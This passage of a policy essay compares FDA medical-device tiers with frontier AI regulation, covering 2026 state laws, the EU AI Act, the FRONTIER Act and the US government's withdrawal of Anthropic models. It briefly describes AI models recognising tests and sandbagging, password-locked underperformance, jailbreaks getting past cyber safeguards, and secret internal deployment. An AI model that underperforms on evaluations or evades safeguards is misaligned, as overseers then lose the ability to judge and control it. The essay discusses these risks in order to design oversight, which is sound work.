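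Opponents of licensing have a stronger argument when they question how much a review would reveal. If an AI regulator's tests revealed little, they would mostly add delay, as in Grennan and Town's model of stents. This is a reason to spend heavily on better tests, but it doesn't show that release without review is the right choice in the meantime, since the developer would know just as little.

### Drugs, reactors and pathogens

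On a podcast released on October 6, 2026, Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported the proposal two days later. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Hinton had just attended a private briefing for US senators and liked an idea discussed there to make developers prove an AI product safe before release.

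Hinton was talking about drugs, which have no equivalent of the three device classes. A new drug generally needs approval before sale even if its risks are modest, so the proposal describes a top tier and leaves open which AI products belong in it. According to IT之家, Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars and said AI should face at least that kind of requirement. A billion dollars is more than ten times the average cost for a PMA device in Makower and colleagues' industry-backed survey. Only a handful of AI companies could pay that much, which is tolerable if the rule covers only their most capable models.

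A former safety lead at OpenAI instead wants AI regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before each frontier release, according to Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes tiers based on a common hazard scale, modelled on two existing schemes. The short American policy document appeared in November, and the copy hosted by The Washington Sun, a news site, names no author. In the first scheme, the Department of Energy categorizes its nuclear facilities by how much harm an accident could do and how far it would reach. In the second, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, from work with harmless microbes to work with viruses such as Ebola.

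Federal agencies and the national laboratories would have six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to test whether the safeguards were adequate. The document would require independent testing before the military or intelligence agencies deployed AI in high-risk missions, but it doesn't propose a general requirement for approval before release. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

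For frontier models, these patterns have one clear advantage over the device classes. A laboratory has to contain a dangerous virus from the day it arrives, even if no one plans to sell anything, whereas most device rules apply at or after the point of sale. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in British oversight. Copying the device classes exactly would leave much of that gap open.

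Like the device statute, biosafety levels also take account of available safeguards. The choice of level depends partly on how deadly a microbe is and how it spreads, and partly on whether doctors have a vaccine or treatment. An AI scale could do the same, since a model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous if companies can fix the flaws before attackers use them.

Hazard is harder to measure for AI than for nuclear material or viruses. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and a laboratory usually knows which viruses it stores. A model's dangerous abilities show up only in a *capability evaluation*, a test of what it can do, and a poor test can miss them. A model may also become more capable when given better tools. A company could therefore have a model at the wrong hazard level without knowing it.

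Developers already sort their own models in roughly this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by the independent evaluator METR, found that all 12 policies it compared set capability thresholds, points at which an ability would pose severe risks and require new safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one example. Capability seems the best available basis for sorting models, since it is more closely tied to harm than computation or opacity. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them, whereas medical device manufacturers don't define the FDA's classes.

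### Who has to prove what

Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. In September 2026, senators were considering one of the proposals before Congress to address this, a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers would have to provide this proof only when asked, and it would concern their conduct. The FDA turned down Harrison.ai's petition partly because a careful company can still make a bad product.

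*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who does the testing | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government must approve the model |
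| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

The proposals differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under an approval rule like MONITOR's, the model stays unreleased, as a pacemaker does while its PMA application is pending. If the government can only block a release, an overworked regulator may let a dangerous model through by failing to act in time. The FDA uses both arrangements. A Class III device needs its approval before sale, while the agency has only a limited time to object to a clinical trial.

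An approval rule is safer when mistakes are irreversible, provided the agency has enough staff. An understaffed agency would face pressure to approve waiting models with little scrutiny. Government testing also has a staffing problem, because AI companies want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models. Independent organizations may find it easier to pay these people, but a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator may look for a lenient one.

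Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would require testing before a developer used a model internally and before release, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. No device class works this way, because the FDA reviews individual devices and cannot limit how quickly a company develops new ones.

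Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately. Hinton guessed in October that things could get much worse within a year or two. If he is even roughly right, the emergency power might be the only measure in force when the government first needs it, and officials would have to decide when to use it without the standards meant to guide that decision.

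## Current frontier AI rules compared with the three classes

Governments have so far adopted mainly the equivalent of Class I, the lowest tier. Three American states and the EU require the largest AI developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but none requires approval before release. The US federal government has no approval law either, but in June 2026 it forced two models off the market and delayed a third.

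### State laws and general controls

California's law, SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, a risk is catastrophic under the law if it could seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

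New York and Illinois have built on this. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as a coordinated set with shared definitions and core duties, to which New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026 and thinks the three laws could become a national standard in practice. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks.

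These duties look much like general controls. Like a toothbrush company, a developer has to disclose and report, but no agency decides whether its product is safe. General controls apply to every device class, but the state laws cover very few AI companies, and those companies would belong in the top tier even though their duties resemble those of the bottom tier.

The state laws also let developers set more of their own standards. SB 53 lists the topics a framework has to cover, but the developer chooses the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A company could comply by publishing a lax framework and following it. A compliance audit would detect violations of the framework but not whether its rules were too weak.

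California left this freedom on purpose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls required transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

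That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but the device statute would require more. It would put these models in Class III while people gathered the evidence, because the stakes are high and little is known about the models.

### The European duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The notification duty has applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later.

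Under the EU AI Act, notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk resembles device listing. The developer also has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties are roughly equivalent to special controls, since they apply to one type of product on top of the basic rules. They are fairly weak, though, because the Act doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing the model.

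### How the US government came to hold back models

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days with a new model. President Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Breaking Defense, 2026).

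Trump signed a milder version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order says that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

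Ten days later, before the voluntary program existed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap in the safeguards that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government published no technical assessment, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

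The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein finds it plausible on its face, because export law covers technology as well as goods and can treat showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. A Fable user receives answers, not the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23.

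According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mythos returned first, to more than 100 American institutions. Fable returned to the public on July 1, 19 days after the letter, with tighter safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model more often.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

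### Licensing without a procedure

Conner and others call this licensing in practice. No rule requires a developer to get permission, but the government asked OpenAI to limit its launch two weeks after its action against Anthropic had shown what it could do. OpenAI could reasonably assume that it might lose the whole product if it refused. The criticism comes from both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary preapproval regime.

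The label fits the GPT-5.6 launch better than the June 12 letter. The government influenced who could use GPT-5.6 before its general release, as a licensing authority would. Fable was already on sale, so the letter was more like a recall order. Device law entitles a company to an informal hearing within ten days of such an order. Two episodes are not much evidence of a settled system. Still, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, while Fable was unavailable, which suggests the government was concerned only with the most powerful models.

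The comparison with premarket approval (PMA) makes the gaps clearer. The last column covers emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

| | Premarket approval | Federal practice in 2026 | Proposed emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published standard** | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | None; the test for covered models is classified | Imminent catastrophic risk |
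| **Deadline** | A goal of 180 FDA days, or 320 with a panel | Up to 30 days of access; no published deadline for a decision | First order lapses within 45 days, a final one after 90 unless renewed |
| **Reasons** | Written explanation of what is missing | No published duty to give any | Written facts and reasons for a final order |
| **Appeal** | To the agency and then a federal court | No published route; Anthropic negotiated in private | Hearing within the department, then a federal court |

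The informal process was much faster than premarket approval. OpenAI waited only 12 days for clearance to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, so delay is a weak objection to what the government did in June. The stronger objection is that the government could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's without telling anyone why.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument although it dislikes FDA-style review. It warns that an "FDA for AI" would be open to political pressure and capture by industry. But a law limits the FDA's powers, and the agency has to give reasons that companies and scientists can challenge. The White House's process has the same faults with few of these checks, so Cato considers it worse than formal licensing. Anthropic believed it had tested Fable with officials and received assurances that the model was safe, and it had no warning that the government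 might use export controls.

Cato's description of the FDA is somewhat flattering, since "reasonable assurance" leaves reviewers a lot of room for judgement. But this helps Cato's case, because device law shows that an agency can have wide discretion over the evidence and still owe the company an explanation.

The best defence of the informal approach is that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. A test for dangerous hacking ability that Congress wrote in 2024 would probably be useless by now. A developer could also train its model to pass a published test without making it safer. Officials may have good reason to keep some tests classified, since a detailed list of dangerous tasks could help attackers. The FDA has had trouble writing performance standards for Class II and a tighter definition of Class III, which also supports some caution.

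These arguments support flexible standards, and perhaps keeping parts of them secret, but they don't justify hiding which models the program covers or how a company can contest a decision. A regulator can tell a developer what it found and let a court review the classified details, even if its tests change next year.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sorts developers into three tiers by size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The lower tiers look much like the state laws, and the act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas.

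| Developer | Size test, over 36 months | Main duties | Nearest device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours | General controls: labelling and reporting of harm |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register every year and pay a fee; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year | General controls: registration and quality rules |
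| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate | Partly special controls, partly PMA |

The top group's duty goes well beyond what the state laws require. The verifier must report at least every six months and consider the company's internal use of its models as well as its public releases. The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the safeguards. This is close to the FDA's weighing of probable benefit against probable risk, and it would make the verifier consider what people lose if a useful model stays off the market. But nobody has a good way to weigh the benefits of better software against a small chance of disaster, and the bill leaves each verifier to propose its own methods for the government to approve.

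The verifier's judgement doesn't determine whether a company can release a model. If the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and later regulations would set the deadline for corrections. A very large developer could release a new model between two reports.

**Gaps in the tiers.** Under the bill, a company has to pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. A company that spent $12 billion developing a model and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, even if it used the world's most capable model internally. Device law, by contrast, would put even a tiny start-up's first pacemaker in Class III. The bill also lets the government raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover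 them.

**Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend any frontier developer's development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does. The secretary would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A company that violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

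By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This is stricter than the FDA's treatment of devices with recalled predicates. The bill's rule makes more sense for AI because a copied model may well have the same dangerous ability as the original.

The bill would protect companies less than it seems to against a repeat of June 12. After a company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have up to 30 days to decide, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until there was a final order. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so under the bill the episode could have ended before the government had to prove anything. The secretary would still have had to give a preliminary reason and notify Congress within three days.

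The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid that limit by citing another reason, such as foreign military use, which the Commerce Department partly relied on in its letter to Anthropic.

Obernolte and his co-sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Congress appears not to have passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

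### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without waiting for Congress to require it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to that of its own employees. The update compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

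These evaluators probably see more than an FDA inspector, who visits a factory from time to time and checks its records and methods. An evaluator who works at the company can follow a model through development and ask engineers about it.

An FDA inspector has far more power over a device maker than METR has over Anthropic. A device maker breaks the law if it refuses to let FDA inspectors into its factory. If they find serious faults, the agency can refuse a PMA application or ask a court to stop sales. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't order Anthropic to fix anything, and its access depends on Anthropic's agreement.

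Redactions can also matter more than "narrow" suggests. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may have been a good reason, but readers had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could still redact the public version.

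### The missing tier

Class III has no working counterpart for frontier AI. The state laws cover part of what general controls do, and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk are a limited version of special controls. The US government has shown that it can stop a model, but a developer can't yet submit evidence that a model meets a known standard and receive a decision with reasons. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't create that procedure, though the MONITOR Act's approval rule would come closer.

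## Applying each device tier to frontier models

Suppose a regulator copied the device classes for AI, and three hypothetical products came up for review in the same month:

- **PumpCheck** is a small model that reads the software in water pumps and reports security flaws. Its maker trained it with 5 × 10^22 operations and sells it to water companies.
- **Heron 4.1** is a general-purpose assistant, slightly better than Heron 4 at most tasks. Its developer used 2 × 10^26 operations.
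- **Heron 5** comes from the same developer, which had found better training methods and needed no more computation than for Heron 4.1. Unlike any earlier Heron model, it can break into a company's network without human help.

The regulator could sort them by compute, by capability or by intended use, and would get different answers.

| Model | By compute | By capability | By intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
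| PumpCheck | Bottom tier or exempt | Middle: attackers could use the flaws it finds | Middle: water companies rely on it |
| Heron 4.1 | Top | Middle, like Heron 4 | Bottom: a general assistant |
| Heron 5 | Top | Top | Bottom: a general assistant |

A compute rule misses PumpCheck and treats the two Herons alike. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's duties for general-purpose models start at 10^23 operations and those for systemic risk at 10^25. Thresholds like these become outdated. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it, but warned that hundreds of models might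 pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

Only capability separates Heron 4.1 from Heron 5. But if capability sets the tier, the regulator has to test a model before it knows the tier, whereas a toothbrush company can look up its class. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so compute works better as a trigger for testing than as the basis for the tier. PumpCheck would need a second trigger, perhaps for any model built for a sensitive field such as hacking or virology.

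Under the device statute, a device's class also depends on whether anyone knows which safeguards work. The table is based on the generous assumption that Heron 4's safeguards have been shown to work in use. Without that assumption, Heron 4 and Heron 4.1 would probably also belong in the top tier.

### Why "same intended use" does little

The invented ceiling camera would need a new review before its maker could sell it for use with babies at home, but Heron's stated purpose never has to change. "Answers questions and carries out tasks on a computer" describes all three Heron models, and it covers both drafting a letter and hacking a power company. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as a leading model for computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and the same list could describe almost any successor.

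Reviewers can't tell from a label that general which benefits and harms to count, and the label doesn't limit what the model can do. The developer could forbid hacking in its terms of use, but Heron 5 would still be able to hack.

It would make more sense to review the conditions of use, meaning who has access to the model, which tools it can operate and which safeguards are on. *Certified Safe* proposes writing these conditions into the model's deployment card and making every other deployment illegal. If the developer then let Heron 4 operate customers' networks, that deployment would need a new review even though neither the model nor its label had changed.

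### Is Heron 4.1 equivalent to Heron 4?

The 510(k) test would go roughly like this:

1. Heron 4 is lawfully on sale, so it can be the predicate.
2. The intended use is the same.
3. The technology differs, because the developer has retrained the model. No written description can show what the new weights will do.
4. The reviewer considers whether the change raises different questions of safety. "Could it help a hacker?" applies to both models. A reviewer who words the question that generally will never stop a model at this step.
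5. The reviewer checks the test methods. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. If Heron 4 had done the same, Heron 4.1 couldn't score higher, and the two would look equal however much the new one had improved.
6. If the scores are close enough, the regulator clears Heron 4.1.

Nearly every new model is more useful than the last, so the FDA's practice of accepting more risk when a device offers more benefit could justify almost any increase in risk.

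The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, already contains a similar test. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by Future of Life Institute, a developer can skip independent outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause severe harm. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and there must be no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers of such models also don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports.

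On paper this is stricter than 510(k) clearance. It also seems to limit chains of comparison, since a reference model must normally have had a full risk assessment, and a model that skipped parts of one probably wouldn't qualify. But the code exempts models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. Like hospital devices from before 1976, they can serve as references without passing the new review, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable.

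Heron 4.1 is slightly better than Heron 4 at most tasks, so its exemption would depend on whether the improvement counts as minor, a judgement the developer makes first.

### Drift and a jump

Models could drift as the invented breathing alarms did. Suppose attackers get past Heron 4's safeguards in 20 of every 1,000 attempts, and each new release is allowed a rate up to 10% higher than its predicate's. The first successor could let through 22 attempts per 1,000 and the second about 24. After eight releases, the limit would be about 43 per 1,000, or 1.1^8 (about 2.14) times the starting rate.

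With Heron 4 as a fixed reference, the limit would stay at 22 no matter how many releases followed, or at 20 if the regulator allowed no increase. The difference would appear quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June 2026, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At that pace, eight releases take about 19 months.

A model's hazard can also rise sharply in a single release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI has since built a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol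 never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the counts at 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The network followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in, but no security team was defending it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show a user of the public version could break into a real company. Eleven successes in 11 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, and every run used the same network. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the change from no successes to success in every run.

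A reviewer with the wrong tests could have missed GPT-6 Astra's sharp increase in hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found this increase overall but much smaller differences on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded in 94% of network attack tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On evading detection, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%.

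With safeguards on, the newer model even looks safer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the measure, then, GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to its predecessor, safer or far more dangerous. A regulator would need the figures with safeguards, which matter most for ordinary customers, and the figures without them, which matter if someone steals the model or finds a reliable jailbreak.

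GPT-6.2 Astra looks more like a modest successor. Both Astra models solved the range every time, so there is no difference between them on a pass-or-fail comparison. But the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168, according to Constantin. An attacker with a fixed budget and no safeguards to get past could afford about 2.6 times as many attacks. By that measure, this one small release added more hazard than eight successive 10% increases would.

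### Repairs to the comparison

A fixed limit on hazard is the most useful repair, but it must specify the test conditions. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) on its ranges, and performance was still improving at that point, so a model that passes with a small token budget could fail with a larger one. The regulator would also need new tests as models mastered the old ones. One test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

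A limit on a model's underlying abilities would keep useful models from people who defend networks. It might be better to limit what attackers can achieve with the safeguards on, and to require stronger security against theft as those abilities grow.

**Withdrawn predicates.** If the developer withdrew Heron 4 because of a hidden fault, Heron 4.1 might well have the same fault, especially if both learned from the same data. Companies recalled most of the faulty device predicates only after the FDA had cleared the next device, so a bar on citing withdrawn models would also have to cover models already on sale that cited them. The EU code does this by giving developers six months to find another reference or complete the full assessment when a reference model loses its status. Six months is too long to wait when the fault is serious, and at OpenAI's recent pace a developer could release two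 more models in that time. A model that a developer retires only because it is obsolete should keep its status.

**Expiry dates.** A model can become more dangerous without changing, because people build better tools around it. *Certified Safe* nonetheless argues against regular renewal, since the frontier moves so quickly, and prefers periodic tests with the latest methods for drawing out a model's abilities. These tests seem more useful than a renewal date alone. Expiry dates for predicates wouldn't stop hazard from rising gradually across releases, because each release could cite a predicate that was only weeks old. To limit that rise, the regulator would have to require a full review of the newest model at set intervals. Even with one full review a year, five successive 10% increases could raise the hazard by 61% between reviews.

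### Evidence for the top tier

Heron 5 has an ability that no predicate had, so the device rules would put it in the top tier. OpenAI's tiers worked in much the same way for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High," and announced before the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it couldn't rule out "Critical" for the new model.

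AISI later found that its results supported the "Critical" rating, but Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Evaluators can evidently disagree about a tier even when the threshold is written down.

A pacemaker trial measures what happens to a sample of the patients the device is for. Researchers can't measure Heron 5's worst harms that way, because they can't let it attack real power companies to see how many blackouts it causes. In place of a clinical trial, the developer would have to combine tests of the model without safeguards, attempts by outside experts to defeat the safeguards, and a staged release with close monitoring.

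The EU code sets a reasonable minimum for the first two. It says evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out its abilities, and in most cases have at least 20 business days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch. That was only one of the model's evaluations, but it shows how little time outside testers may get.

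A reviewer reading safeguard results would want to know how often a persistent attacker succeeds, not just how often a single request does. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times will succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be quite different.

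A staged release comes closest to a trial, but it has to last long enough to reveal rare failures. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to extend access to its paying users over the following days. A few days can reveal only common failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million uses without a failure, and someone has to notice any that occur.

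**Models that recognize tests.** Unlike a pacemaker, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. *Certified Safe* compares dishonest testing of AI with the Volkswagen scandal, in which 11 million cars were fitted with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned the truth in 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors. An AI developer could cheat similarly by training a model to imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password. A model might also learn to underperform in tests without anyone intending it. The EU code treats this as a form of deception and requires evaluators to use methods that reduce the risk, such as further training to bring out hidden abilities.

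A model can't fake a successful break-in, even if it recognises the test, so GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are good evidence of ability. A failed break-in is weaker evidence of inability because the model may have held back, although nothing suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol did. Good behaviour is also weak evidence if the model knows it is being tested. Results that put a model in the top tier are therefore more reliable than results that might move it to a lower one, which is another reason to make the developer prove that a lower tier is safe.

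**Harm to outsiders.** Heart patients can accept the risk of a pacemaker because they also stand to benefit, and people who join a device trial consent to it. If a criminal uses Heron 5 to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients there never agreed to that risk and may never have used an AI model. If regulators weighed total benefits against total harms, as the FDA does for a device's intended patients, they could justify a large risk to outsiders because many customers found the model useful.

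Rules for rocket launches offer a better pattern. The Federal Aviation Administration caps the expected number of casualties from a commercial launch at 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches, whatever the satellite is worth to its owner. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI model that precisely, and *Certified Safe* doubts it is reasonable to expect such figures. A regulator could still set a separate limit on danger to outsiders, for example by refusing to approve any model that gives untrained people effective help with a biological weapon, however useful it is otherwise.

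The FDA has recently taken about ten months on average after submission to decide on premarket approval, not counting the trial. OpenAI released three important models within five months in 2026, so at that pace a model that waited ten months would be about four releases behind. Even the 112-day goal for 510(k) clearance is longer than the recent gaps between releases.

A slow review might be worth it for a model like Heron 5. But if every release took ten months, developers would probably save up improvements for fewer, larger releases, each harder to compare with the last. They could also use the models internally during the review. The early test plan in *Certified Safe* would save time, as would a much shorter review for models that stay below a fixed limit.

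### Use inside the company

Most device rules apply at the point of sale, which would be too late for Heron 5. Before the developer had any customers, its employees might connect the model to the internet, let it write the company's security software, or use it to train the next model.

OpenAI says it set an earlier gate for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) that could block internal use. It says it also monitored the model's full activity, including its written reasoning. But a company can drop a gate like this whenever it becomes inconvenient. The EU code covers the whole life of a model but requires a full risk assessment only before the model goes on the market and in certain later circumstances.

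A better precedent in device law is the permission a company needs before testing a risky device on patients. An AI regulator could require similar permission before employees use a model outside a secure test environment. This would be difficult to enforce because a developer could copy a model after a supervised training run and use it secretly. For this reason, *Certified Safe* rates secret internal deployment as a "deep" challenge, meaning one that needs much more work before an approval scheme can succeed. The paper recommends protecting whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to notice such use.

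### Withdrawal

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. No device company can recall an implant that fast. A sudden withdrawal can disrupt other companies whose products depend on the model.

Withdrawal doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic antifreeze chemical went on sale across the United States. *Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, but more than 100 people died before they had collected the remaining 234 gallons. Regulators couldn't retrieve published weights in the same way, because people can copy them endlessly and nobody has a list of everyone who holds them.

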